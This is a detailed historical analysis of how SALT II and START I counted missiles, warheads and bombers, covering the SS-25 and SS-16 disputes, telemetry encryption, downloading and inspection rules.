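Under the treaty, a missile was new if it differed from the types that had flown by 1 May 1979 in any one of these ways: it had a different number of stages (the rocket sections that fire one after another), any stage used solid propellant instead of liquid or the reverse, or its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than five percent. The figures below are invented to show how the test worked.

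| | Existing missile | Modernised version | New type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and propellant | Three, all solid | Three, all solid | Three, all solid |
| Length | 20 m | 20.8 m (+4%) | 20 m |
| Largest diameter | 1.8 m | 1.8 m | 1.8 m |
| Launch-weight | 50,000 kg | 52,000 kg (+4%) | 50,060 kg (+0.1%) |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,040 kg (+4%) | 1,060 kg (+6%) |

The modernised version is longer and heavier than the original but stays within the limit on every line. The missile in the last column counts as a new type because it carries 60 kilograms more payload, although it would look exactly like the original in a satellite photograph.

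As with the limit on silo size, the fixed baseline ruled out repeated small increases. The limit also applied to reductions, except those that came from carrying fewer reentry vehicles or decoys. After the two sides had agreed on five percent, the Soviet delegation suggested limiting only increases, which would have let either side develop any number of smaller missiles. American analysts suspected that the delegation was looking for a loophole.

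The five percent figure came partly from what each side could measure. The Carter administration first sought a ban on nearly all changes to existing ICBMs, including their guidance systems and reentry vehicles. The Soviet military objected, and so did the Defense Department, because it had such changes planned. American officials also concluded that their cameras and sensors would have trouble detecting a change smaller than five percent.

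The final rule left out accuracy, so a missile could become much more accurate, and therefore much more dangerous to hardened targets, without counting as a new type. The Federation of American Scientists quoted a senior official as saying the treaty would let the Soviets make "endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters."

The permitted new type could change somewhat during development. Its stages and propellants had to match those of the first one launched, but the five percent limit on changes to its size and weight took effect only after the 25th launch, or after the last launch before deployment if that came earlier.

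### The SS-16 and the SS-20

The negotiators banned one Soviet missile, the SS-16, by name rather than by measurements. The SS-16 was a three-stage, solid-fuel ICBM. Its first two stages were the basis for the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that SALT II did not count. The Americans feared that in a crisis Soviet crews could add a third stage to their SS-20s and gain a large number of uncounted ICBMs.

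A general rule already prohibited converting launchers for shorter-range missiles into ICBM launchers. But according to the official American history of the treaty, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation, SS-16 deployments would have been very hard to tell from SS-20 deployments. The Soviet Union therefore promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. It also promised not to produce the missile's third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle, which a crew would have needed for the conversion.

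The ban on testing mattered most, because the third stage had failed repeatedly in flight and Soviet engineers could not perfect it without more tests. That record probably made the missile easier to give up. Even so, this was the first time either side had agreed to cancel a new offensive weapon before deploying it.

The treaty named the SS-16, so there was no argument over how to classify it, but there was still disagreement over what the Soviet Union was doing with the ones it had. Somewhere between 40 and 200 SS-16s remained in storage at the Plesetsk test centre, along with a few mobile launchers that could fire them. The treaty prohibited deploying these missiles but not keeping them. In March 1983 the Defense Department told a senator that it did not believe mobile SS-16s were operational at Plesetsk. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported a "probable violation" there,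 while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. It repeated that finding until 1987 but never made it firmer.

### The SS-25 as a modernised SS-13

In late October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, an ICBM designed to carry ten warheads, and told the United States that this was its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested another missile, which the Americans called the SS-25. The SS-25 had three solid-fuel stages and a single warhead, and could be carried by truck. Soviet officials said it was a modernised SS-13.

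The SS-13 had first flown in 1965. Problems with its guidance and motor held it back, and the Soviet Union deployed only 60. But like the SS-25, it had three solid-fuel stages, so the SS-25 passed the parts of the test that required no measurement, the number of stages and the type of fuel. SALT II did not list which old missiles a government could modernise, and nothing in it excluded an unsuccessful one from the 1960s. Most Carter administration officials had expected the treaty to make the Soviet Union choose between a new single-warhead missile and a new missile with MIRVs, but if the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, as the Soviet Union claimed, it could have both.

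Some analysts suggested that the Soviet Union could also have argued that the SS-25 was a variant of the SS-24, because the SS-24 was still in development and its measurements were not yet fixed. The Soviet Union never made this argument and continued to claim that the SS-25 was a variant of the SS-13.

The dispute was therefore mainly about throw-weight. The American arms control agency said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. The Soviet Union said the difference did not exceed five percent. In June 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, said the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's. The Soviet Union would not disclose either missile's specifications, so American analysts had to calculate both throw-weights.

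If the American estimate of the SS-13's throw-weight is set at 100 units, the estimate for the SS-25 is 150. If the SS-25 estimate was correct, the SS-13's true throw-weight must have been at least 143 for the Soviet claim to hold, because 150 ÷ 143 is about 1.05. If both estimates were wrong, smaller errors would be enough. For example, if the SS-13's true throw-weight was 18 percent above the estimate and the SS-25's was 18 percent below, the figures would be 118 and 123, a difference of about 4 percent.

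An error of that size is easier to believe for the SS-13. The United States never obtained complete data on its launch-weight or throw-weight because the missile flew in the mid-1960s, when American surveillance was less effective. In 1983, officials conceded that they knew too little about it to make a direct accusation.

The evidence on the SS-25 improved with time. The Federation of American Scientists counted four or five flights by March 1984. Gertz (1986), describing a secret American report, put the total at more than 20 by early 1986. Each flight could improve the estimate for the new missile but did not supply the missing data on the old one.

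### Half the throw-weight

The United States also had a fallback argument that did not depend on the SS-13's weight. If an existing type of single-warhead ICBM had a device for aiming its reentry vehicle, SALT II required the reentry vehicle to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight. This rule was meant to stop a government from deploying a missile with one small warhead and plenty of spare capacity, then quickly adding more warheads.

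The rule drew on how designers divided the payload. On most ICBMs with MIRVs, the reentry vehicles made up about half the throw-weight, and the bus and other equipment made up the rest. If a missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and the bus takes up 500, a single reentry vehicle weighing 250 kilograms leaves room for another like it, but one weighing 500 leaves none.

American intelligence reportedly estimated that the SS-25's reentry vehicle made up 40 to 50 percent of the missile's throw-weight. In the example, the vehicle would weigh 400 to 500 kilograms and leave no more than 100 kilograms to spare, too little for a second vehicle of the same weight. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that even one extra warhead was improbable. Dewey (1987), in the Heritage Foundation paper *The Verification Issue*, still thought it uncertain whether the SS-25 carried two or three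 warheads. To carry that many, the missile would have needed warheads much lighter than the vehicle American intelligence thought it had observed.

This rule compared two parts of the same missile, so analysts did not have to reconstruct a weapon from the 1960s. But they still had to know what the missile carried during a flight test. The administration's first public finding rested on a single flight test. Soviet officials replied that the real reentry vehicle did weigh more than half the throw-weight, and implied that a lighter instrument package had replaced it in testing.

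The half-weight rule applied only to types that had flown by May 1979, so the SS-25 could break it only if the Soviet Union was right that the missile was not new. Reagan's message to Congress of 1 February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985) nevertheless listed violations of both the modernisation rule and the new-type rule. That December the administration again presented the half-weight charge as an alternative that would apply if one accepted the Soviet argument.

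### Why the test needed telemetry

Analysts could calculate a missile's weight from its telemetry, which typically came on 40 to 60 radio channels and included data on speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and warhead releases.

Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's mass at any moment equals its thrust divided by its acceleration. If analysts can read the acceleration from telemetry and estimate the thrust, they can calculate the mass. If their thrust estimate is five percent too high, their mass estimate will also be five percent too high.

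Throw-weight is harder to estimate because analysts must also subtract the weight of the empty final stage. Suppose the stage and payload together weigh 1,500 kilograms when the fuel runs out, including 500 for the stage. A five percent error in the total would be 75 kilograms, or 7.5 percent of the 1,000-kilogram payload, which by itself exceeds the treaty's allowance.

When the Soviet Union encrypted its telemetry, American analysts could still record the signals but could not read them. Encryption was so sensitive that for several years American negotiators could not mention it by name, until a Soviet negotiator did. The CIA and other intelligence agencies wanted a complete ban on encryption. The Carter administration decided not to seek one, partly because it would have restricted American tests too, and partly because negotiators thought the Soviet Union would never agree. Soviet officials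 suspected the United States of using verification as a cover for collecting military secrets.

The compromise, a clause under Article XV, let each side encrypt its telemetry except when doing so "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty" (Federation of American Scientists).

That exception mattered because the Soviet Union had heavily encrypted data from two SS-18 tests, on 29 July and 21 December 1978, including, for the first time, data that would have helped the United States work out throw-weight. Secretary of State Vance told Dobrynin in a note that the agreement should ban encryption that impeded verification, as it had on those two dates. Dobrynin accepted the note, but the Soviet government would not directly acknowledge that such encryption would violate the treaty. According to the American government, the Soviet side stated at the Vienna summit that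 information about quantities the treaty limited must not be encrypted.

From about 1981 the Soviet Union encrypted much more of its missile test data. Published estimates of the encrypted share ranged from 30 to 98 percent. Earle thought the increase came because the United States had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty, though he called this a "subjective view".

Both governments accepted the clause but interpreted it differently. The Americans considered encryption illegal if it hid data they needed to calculate a quantity in the treaty, such as throw-weight. Soviet officials answered that none of their encryption impeded verification, and that they could discuss the matter if the United States said which channels it needed. The Americans replied that the Soviets already knew which channels those were.

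The Vienna statement supports the American reading, since the treaty limited throw-weight. But a Senate staff report on the treaty had warned that there were no agreed criteria for deciding when encryption impeded verification, and Reagan administration officials later conceded that the decision was a "judgment call". It depended on what American analysts needed, and disclosing that might reveal how they worked.

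The Federation of American Scientists thought the United States should name the channels anyway, arguing that this would reveal little if the Soviet Union was already blocking them. That is persuasive for channels the Americans had clearly lost, but a complete list would also have shown Soviet engineers which of the remaining open channels American analysts relied on.

### Charges and replies

Reagan was cautious at first, saying in March 1983 that it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. His administration's charges then became firmer:

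- January 1984. The SS-25 was a "probable violation" of the new-type rule, on evidence that was "somewhat ambiguous". The encryption was a violation. (Both findings are in the report held by the Reagan Library (1984).)
- February 1985. The SS-25 was a violation.
- December 1985. Nearly three years of tests had provided "convincing evidence" about the SS-25's throw-weight, and its deployment that year was a further violation, according to The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985). The administration added a charge that the Soviet Union had concealed which launcher the missile used in tests.

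The administration distinguished violations of legal obligations from violations of political commitments. When the United States made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify SALT II, the signatories' legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose ended, and only political commitments remained. All the SS-25 tests came later, so even if the Americans were right about the missile, the Soviet Union had violated only a political commitment.

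In June 1985 the Soviet government said that no second new missile existed and that Reagan knew this (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*). It accused Washington of inventing the charge to justify the MX and the Midgetman. The Midgetman, a small American missile, would itself have been a second new type, but the United States had not yet flight-tested it and so had broken no rule. In October Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, called the SS-25's deployment an "unquestionable violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*). A Soviet spokesman rejected the accusation the next day.

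Assessments outside government were divided. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted to preserve the treaties, found the SS-25 charge unproven and the SS-16 evidence "shaky at best", but concluded that the United States was probably justified in complaining about encryption. That conclusion is somewhat more credible because it went against the group's own policy. The group also argued that a mobile missile with one warhead was no threat to American security, and that many American defence specialists had recommended such missiles. According to a Los Angeles Times (1986) opinion article, most arms control experts challenged the administration's conclusions, though an opinion article is poor evidence of what most experts thought. Dewey counted the SS-25 among the most serious Soviet violations.

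The evidence public by 1986 suggests that the American claim about throw-weight was more likely right than wrong. The alleged difference was very large, more tests had been observed, and the Soviet explanation required sizeable errors that all happened to favour Moscow. But the claim was not proven, because the figure for the SS-13 remained doubtful.

The five percent rule narrowed the dispute. The Soviet Union had rejected the American definition of a heavy missile in the argument over the SS-19, but with the SS-25 it accepted the five percent rule and said that its missile complied. The two sides now disagreed about the values of two weights, which were matters of fact.

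The precision of the rule contributed little to the dispute. The Americans alleged a difference of 50 percent and the Soviets admitted to no more than five, so a threshold of 10 or 20 percent would have produced the same disagreement. The two sides had no agreed weight for the SS-13, because the treaty set May 1979 as the baseline date without recording the measurements of the missiles that existed then. Dewey complained that the Soviets never released data on their weapons. They had in fact declared totals in 1979, but only for launchers and bombers, with no missile weights.

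The negotiators could have added the weights, or at least listed the types that each side could modernise. But the weights would have revealed military secrets, and the other side would still have needed readable telemetry to check them. A list would have restricted American modernisation as well. The two sides later took the first and harder option in START I, which required them to exchange weights and generally banned encrypting telemetry.

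### The end of American observance

For several years the Reagan administration kept observing SALT II while accusing the Soviet Union of violating it. In June 1985 Reagan agreed to retire a Poseidon submarine when a new Trident entered service, which kept the United States within the treaty's missile limits. He continued the policy past the treaty's expiry date that December.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. In his 1987 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, he gave the pattern of Soviet violations as his main reason. He cited the SS-25, the encryption, the concealment of launchers, and a Soviet total of launchers and bombers above the 2,504 that existed when the treaty was signed. He also complained of the continuing Soviet buildup and slow progress in the arms talks. The Soviet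 Union asked for a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in July 1986, but neither side changed its position.

The United States stayed within the limits for six more months. On 28 November 1986 it deployed its 131st bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles, exceeding the combined ceiling of 1,320 on those bombers and launchers for missiles with MIRVs. It had evidently been exactly at the limit with 130 such bombers, which implies 1,190 launchers. Reagan could have offset the extra bomber by retiring a launcher, as he had done with the Poseidon submarine the year before, but he chose not to.

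## START I gives each missile type a fixed number of warheads, 1982–1991

In September 1990 the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers, the same number it had declared when it signed SALT II in 1979. According to treaty data reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1991), the missiles in those launchers counted as 6,612 warheads under START I, while the 1979 force could have carried at most 5,690. The Soviet Union had reduced the number of its single-warhead missiles and added 89 SS-24s with ten warheads each.

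SALT II had limited the warheads on each missile but not the total. Talks on a successor began in 1982, with an American proposal that included a limit of 850 deployed ballistic missiles for each side and large cuts in throw-weight. The talks stopped in December 1983, when the Soviet Union refused to set a date for the next round because NATO had begun deploying new intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

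By December 1987, when President Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Washington, the two sides had agreed on ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. In their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1987), they instructed their negotiators to add a ceiling of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles. Rowny, who had complained that SALT limited launchers rather than warheads, which did the killing, attended as one of Reagan's arms control advisers.

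The treaty of 1991 spread the reductions over seven years from its entry into force.

| Ceiling | United States, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles (with their launchers) and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Warheads on missiles and bombers | 10,563 | 10,271 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
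| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
| Throw-weight of ballistic missiles, in metric tons | 2,361 | 6,626 | none | none | 3,600 |

The leaders had spoken of 50 percent reductions, but by the treaty's count, the American warhead total had to fall by 43 percent and the Soviet total by 42 percent. The throw-weight ceiling required the Soviet Union to cut its throw-weight by 46 percent, but would have let the United States add more than 1,200 tons.

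### A unit of account

A "warhead" in START I was not a physical object. The American government's commentary on the treaty, available from the Federation of American Scientists, calls it a "unit of account", and the treaty used "reentry vehicle" for the thing on the missile. To find a state's total for missiles, an analyst multiplied the number of deployed missiles of each type by the number of warheads attributed to that type, then added up the results. For the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, the calculation was:

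308 missiles × 10 warheads = 3,080

This one type made up about a third of the Soviet total for ballistic missiles.

The Soviet Union could reduce the 3,080 warheads counted for its SS-18s only by eliminating silos, which the separate limit on heavy missiles required it to do. Emptying silos would not lower the total, because every deployed launcher counted as holding a missile. A new silo counted as loaded once builders had finished digging it and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after they broke ground, whichever came first. The Soviet Union also could not declare that its SS-18s carried fewer warheads, because the treaty fixed the number at ten per missile.

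### The list of December 1987

The numbers for existing missiles came from the joint statement at the Washington summit. In it, Reagan and Gorbachev listed a warhead number for every type of ballistic missile on both sides and agreed to "proceed from the assumption" that the missiles carried that many. Seven of the types had also been on the SALT II list, which recorded the most reentry vehicles each type had released in a test by May 1979.

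| Missile | Most released in tests (SALT II) | Attributed number (START I) |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 | 3 |
| Poseidon | 14 | 10 |
| Trident I (the C-4) | 7 | 8 |
| SS-17 | 4 | 4 |
| SS-18 | 10 | 10 |
| SS-19 | 6 | 6 |
| SS-N-18 | 7 | 7 in 1987, 3 in the treaty |

Among the newer missiles, the leaders listed the American MX and the Soviet SS-24 and SS-N-20 at ten warheads each, Trident II at eight, and the SS-N-23 at four.

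For American missiles, the list followed declared loads rather than test records. The count fell from seven warheads to three for Minuteman III and from 14 to ten for Poseidon, matching the loads the CIA had assumed in the 1970s. The count for Trident I rose by one, to the load the United States had planned for it.

The change determined which side appeared to have more warheads. Under the START I numbers, the Soviet Union had 1,206 more ballistic missile warheads than the United States in September 1990. If the negotiators had kept the SALT II maxima for the seven missiles in the table, the United States would have had 10,594 and the Soviet Union 10,312, an American lead of 282. The United States would also have had to cut 5,694 warheads instead of 3,310 to reach the ceiling of 4,900, and many of those warheads would never have been on its missiles.

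The declared loads were therefore closer to the truth, but neither side could confirm them by watching flight tests.

In 1987 the leaders told their negotiators to develop procedures for verifying the number of warheads on each missile type. They had some reason to expect this to succeed, because at the same summit they signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles that allowed inspectors onto each other's territory, and they told the negotiators to build on it. Even so, the two sides agreed on the numbers before they agreed on how to check them. This is evidence against their having accepted the numbers because they could verify them, though they would probably not have signed START I without the inspections.

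The joint statement records no bargaining over particular missiles, but the final text's treatment of the SS-11 shows that a missile's warhead count could depend more on agreement than on hardware. Under the treaty's general rule, each reentry vehicle counted as one warhead. Some SS-11s carried a cluster of three reentry vehicles that all fell around one target, yet under an exception in an agreed statement, all 326 SS-11s counted as one warhead each. The exception would have left out 652 reentry vehicles if every SS-11 had carried three, but only some did, so the real number was smaller. On a new missile with the same kind of cluster, every reentry vehicle would have counted.

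The treaty also barred both sides from testing or deploying a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to its type, and no missile could have more than ten. The three-warhead limit on Minuteman III, a separate American promise in SALT II, thus became part of the central count. In March 1990 the negotiators confirmed that both sides would keep to the 1987 numbers until the treaty took effect. A missile that carried fewer warheads than its type's number still counted as carrying the full number.

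### Missiles that did not exist yet

The negotiators could not list warhead numbers for future missiles, so they agreed to count each missile of a new type as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles that type had carried in a flight test, including simulated releases.

On its own, this would have rewarded a government for testing too little. It could have built a large missile, tested it with three reentry vehicles, counted it as three, and kept room for several more. The treaty therefore set a minimum, known informally as the 40 percent rule:

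minimum number of warheads = (40% × throw-weight) ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down

Here are three missiles with invented weights.

| | Missile A | Missile B | Missile C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw-weight | 2,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 2,000 kg |
| Lightest reentry vehicle tested | 150 kg | 150 kg | 250 kg |
| Minimum | 800 ÷ 150 = 5.3, so 5 | 800 ÷ 150 = 5.3, so 5 | 800 ÷ 250 = 3.2, so 3 |
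| Most reentry vehicles in a test | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Counts as | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Missile A counts as five warheads although nobody has seen it release more than three. A designer could lower the minimum, as with Missile C, by testing only heavy reentry vehicles. But the owner could not later test lighter ones on that missile if they would raise its warhead count, so the owner would have to rely on a combination that had never flown.

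Reentry vehicles usually made up about half of a missile's throw-weight, but according to the American commentary, some Soviet designs were less efficient, so the Soviet delegation insisted on 40 percent so that the rule would never over-count. At 50 percent, Missile A would have counted as six warheads. For a force of 100 such missiles, using 40 percent instead would have lowered the count by 100 warheads.

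The rule also applied to new missiles with one reentry vehicle. Rearranging the formula shows that such a missile counted as one warhead if its reentry vehicle weighed more than a fifth of the throw-weight. SALT II had set the threshold at half for the existing missiles it covered, so START I allowed more spare capacity. START I also replaced the prohibition with a higher count, so a government could deploy a missile with a very light reentry vehicle, but the missile would use up more of its warhead total.

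The treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces, defines the minimum as "the nearest integer that is smaller than the result" of the division. Read literally, this would turn a result of exactly 5 into 4, which could have caused trouble. The American commentary works through an example that comes to 4.4, so it does not show how to treat a whole-number result.

The 40 percent rule did not automatically cover a missile whose front section was of a "fundamentally new design". The two governments would have to decide each such case in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which handled questions about the treaty. Until they agreed, the missile would count as having the largest number of warheads it had carried in a test. Each side could have no more than two such new types while the treaty lasted, which kept the exception from becoming a way around the rule.

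### Taking warheads off

START I also let each side lower the number of warheads attributed to some of its existing missiles by removing warheads from them, a practice called downloading. Downloading allowed a government to meet the warhead ceilings while keeping more of its missiles.

A 1992 chart in Mehuron's *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* appears to give the force that the United States expected to keep under START I: 50 MX missiles with 500 warheads, 500 Minuteman IIIs with 900, and 18 Trident submarines with 3,456, for a total of 4,856. If each Minuteman III had still counted as three warheads, the total would have been 5,456, and the United States would have had to retire at least 186 Minuteman IIIs to get below 4,900. Downloading let it keep all 500 with 900 warheads, which it could do, for example, by leaving three on 200 missiles and one on the other 300.

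Each side could lower its warhead count by up to 1,250 at any one time by removing warheads from no more than three types of missile. The treaty named one type for each side, the Minuteman III for the United States and the SS-N-18 for the Soviet Union. For the other two types, the reduction was limited to 500 warheads in total and four per missile.

The Soviet Union had already downloaded the SS-N-18 when the negotiators settled these limits. In late 1990 Soviet officials said they had reduced all of these submarine missiles from seven warheads to three and destroyed the platforms that held seven. On 30 December the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured Secretary of State James Baker in a letter that the remaining front ends could not carry more than three. The United States agreed to count each missile as three warheads, but only if the four removed from it counted against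 the Soviet downloading allowance. With 224 missiles deployed, this used 896 of the 1,250 warheads in the allowance and left 354 for other missiles.

Downloading was contentious because a government could reverse it. A downloaded missile could still lift its original load, and START I did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed. A state that had used its full downloading allowance and later broke out of the treaty could add 1,250 warheads, about a quarter of the ceiling on ballistic missile warheads, without building any new missiles. Retiring whole missiles and eliminating their silos would take much longer to undo.

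However, downloading Minuteman III made each silo a less valuable target for as long as the warheads stayed off, which eased the problem MIRVs had created under SALT.

The negotiators tried to make reversal slower and easier to notice:

- A state that downloaded Minuteman III, or took more than two warheads off any other missile, had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and fit a new one.
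- It could not keep ICBMs of one type but with different attributed numbers at the same base, or submarine missiles of one type with different numbers at bases on the same ocean.
- It could not raise a type's number again.
- If it downloaded an ICBM to six warheads, for example, it could not deploy any new type of ICBM with more than six. A parallel rule applied to submarine missiles, but downloading Minuteman III or the SS-N-18 did not trigger either rule.

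The platform rule was the hardest of these safeguards to enforce, although it looked like the strongest. The treaty did not define a platform, and the negotiators never tried to agree on exactly what had to be destroyed. Each side decided that for itself, and the other had no right to watch or confirm the destruction. Except for Minuteman III, a missile that lost only one or two warheads could keep its old platform, including the empty warhead positions.

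The United States used the option less than the 1992 chart suggests. Later American treaty data, published by the Acronym Institute, list 500 Minuteman IIIs with 1,200 warheads. That total would fit 150 missiles with one warhead each and 350 with three each.

### What each side could check

Three sources of information supported the count. The first was a data exchange much larger than any in SALT. In 1979 the two governments had declared totals in ten categories. For START I they listed their missiles, launchers and bombers base by base, with the technical characteristics of each type. They had to update the lists every six months and report most changes within five days.

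According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, another part of the American commentary, the two sides had agreed on the warhead number and throw-weight of each existing missile type. Most of the other data were only declarations, which either side could still challenge. The agreement on throw-weight, to the nearest 50 kilograms, provided the kind of baseline that had been missing in the argument over the SS-25 and the SS-13. Each side also had to exhibit its missiles so that the other could measure them, and each could send inspectors up to 15 times a year to compare declared numbers with what was at a base.

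Telemetry was the second source. START I required each side to broadcast all the measurements its missiles made during a flight test, and banned encryption, jamming and beams so narrow that only a few receivers could pick them up. Afterwards the testing side had to hand over tapes of the broadcast, identify the channels that carried acceleration data, and give the times at which the stages and reentry vehicles separated. This settled the earlier argument over which side should name the channels that mattered.

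The treaty allowed exceptions for eleven flight tests a year, but only for data from the front section of the missile, including the reentry vehicles. The other side could still read the data from the rocket stages, which it needed to estimate throw-weight and so apply the 40 percent rule.

The third source was reentry vehicle inspections. Each side could carry out ten a year to confirm that a deployed missile held no more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. Soviet inspectors could confirm, for example, that a Minuteman III carried three, which no satellite or radar could have shown them.

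The inspectors had confirmed the warhead count for one missile on one day. The strength of this evidence about the rest of the force depends on how many missiles a cheating government would have to overload. Suppose the United States had secretly put seven warheads on some of its 500 Minuteman IIIs. Suppose also that Soviet inspectors used all ten inspections on that force, checking one randomly chosen missile each time, and that the Americans had no time to remove the extra warheads.

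| Share of missiles overloaded | Extra warheads | Chance of detection in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 100 | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 200 | 65% | 99% |

Ten inspections a year were thus unlikely to catch a handful of extra warheads but fairly likely to catch hundreds. This estimate is optimistic, because inspectors had to divide their visits among several missile types, and a government planning to cheat would have tried to anticipate the visits.

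The treaty also limited ways to avoid inspections. Submarines in dry dock were exempt from inspection, so each side could have no more than two in dry dock near each submarine base. The treaty banned underground shelters that submarines could enter, because the Soviet Union had started to build three. Inspectors could not visit bases during a notified dispersal of their mobile missiles, and the treaty restricted how often such exercises could take place.

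An inspection could reveal that a country had already put a large number of warheads back on its missiles. To restore the 896 warheads it had taken off the SS-N-18, the Soviet Union would have had to refit all 224 missiles, and an inspection of any one of them would have revealed the change. Inspections could not show how many warheads were in storage, whether the owner had destroyed the old platforms, or what a missile would carry the following month.

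## START I counts fewer weapons than heavy bombers can carry, 1985–1991

START I counted most missiles as carrying close to their real number of warheads, and inspectors could check that number. For heavy bombers, the two governments deliberately agreed on numbers well below what the aircraft could carry. SALT II did not need such numbers because it counted each bomber once and did not limit the total number of warheads.

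The rule is in Article III of the treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces:

- The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each.
- The first 180 Soviet bombers equipped for them counted as eight each.
- Above those thresholds, a bomber counted as the largest number of such missiles that any aircraft of the same type and variant was equipped to carry.
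- Every other nuclear-armed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs and short-range missiles it carried.

"Long-range" meant more than 600 kilometres. The treaty also capped the load at 20 of these missiles on an American bomber and 16 on a Soviet one, so the most that each side could leave out of the count under the thresholds was:

United States: 150 × 20 − 150 × 10 = 3,000 − 1,500 = 1,500

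Soviet Union: 180 × 16 − 180 × 8 = 2,880 − 1,440 = 1,440

In its commentary, the US government calls these warheads "potentially unaccountable" and describes the two numbers as roughly comparable. The commentary is also available from the Federation of American Scientists.

The real forces were less evenly matched. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists the warheads that each type of bomber added to the count in September 1990, and we can calculate the number of aircraft from those figures and the counting rule.

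| | American aircraft | Counted as | Soviet aircraft | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With long-range cruise missiles | 189 | 1,968 | 99 | 792 |
| Other nuclear-armed bombers | 385 | 385 | 63 | 63 |
| Total | 574 | 2,353 | 162 | 855 |

The Soviet Union had only 99 cruise-missile bombers, so it could have left out at most 792 missiles, not 1,440. The United States was 39 aircraft over its threshold and could choose which bombers to list above it. Its total of 1,968 warheads is consistent with listing 39 B-52Gs, which counted as 12 each. Listing 39 of the later B-52Hs with room for 20 each would have added 780 warheads instead of 468.

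### How far a force could exceed 6,000

A side that used its full allowance of 4,900 ballistic missile warheads had 1,100 of its total warhead allowance left for bombers. How many weapons its bombers could carry under that limit depended on the kind of bomber. In the table, each side has 4,900 missile warheads and fully loaded bombers. Bombers without cruise missiles carry 16 weapons each, which is the load that *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) gives for the B-2.

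| Bombers | Treaty count | Weapons, including missile warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 110 American, all with cruise missiles | 6,000 | 7,100 |
| 137 Soviet, all with cruise missiles | 5,996 | 7,092 |
| 93 American with cruise missiles, 170 with bombs and short-range missiles | 6,000 | 9,480 |

The discount on cruise missiles let either side exceed 6,000 by about 1,100. The one-warhead rule for other bombers could add far more, and it mainly helped the United States, which had more of these aircraft. The 170 bombers in the last row are the 95 B-1s of 1990 and the 75 B-2s that the Bush administration planned to buy.

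The Congressional Budget Office's projection was higher still, at about 10,500 US strategic warheads. Its director, Robert Reischauer, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1991 that the United States could keep more than 10,000 under the limit of 6,000. He attributed the difference to rules that exempted some weapons on bombers "and other delivery platforms", so bombers may not account for all of the difference.

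His figures also show that while the treaty count had to fall by 43 percent, the actual number of American warheads would fall by only 19 percent, from about 12,900 to 10,500. The administration was already planning to cut to 11,500 without the treaty.

### From every weapon to one per bomber

In the early 1980s, Soviet negotiators wanted each weapon on a bomber to count the same as a missile warhead. The Americans refused because, as Rowny recalled, they thought their bombers needed many weapons to get through Soviet air defences.

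In the autumn of 1985, the Soviet Union proposed a ceiling of 6,000 "nuclear charges" that included bombs and short-range attack missiles, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*. Reagan accepted the number but applied it only to ballistic missile warheads and air-launched cruise missiles. Time's *Reagan Makes a New Offer* pointed out that the United States had a significant lead in the weapons he left out.

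The two sides settled how to treat bombs and short-range missiles at the summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, where Marshal Akhromeyev and Paul Nitze led a working group through the night. The Soviet minutes, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986, Record of Conversations* (1986), show that Nitze offered to count every bomber toward the limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers, and cruise missiles toward the limit of 6,000 warheads, but would not count bombs or short-range missiles.

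Akhromeyev first argued that missiles and bombers should follow the same principles. "A heavy bomber is a heavy bomber," he said. Later, citing the limited range of bombs and short-range missiles, he proposed that an aircraft carrying only these weapons count as one launcher and one warhead, like an old single-warhead Minuteman. Nitze had wanted the weapons to count as zero and objected even to this, but then asked only that the text state the rule clearly.

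In his U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview, Rowny, who was also in the room, remembered the offer as a "pleasant surprise" and "entirely satisfactory." He believed it came from his own talks with two Soviet officials a month earlier at Dagomys, on the Black Sea. His account of those talks is inconsistent. In one passage he says the idea was to count a bomber with only bombs as one weapon, and in another he says it was to count all the cruise missiles on a bomber as one warhead. START I adopted the first idea but not the second.

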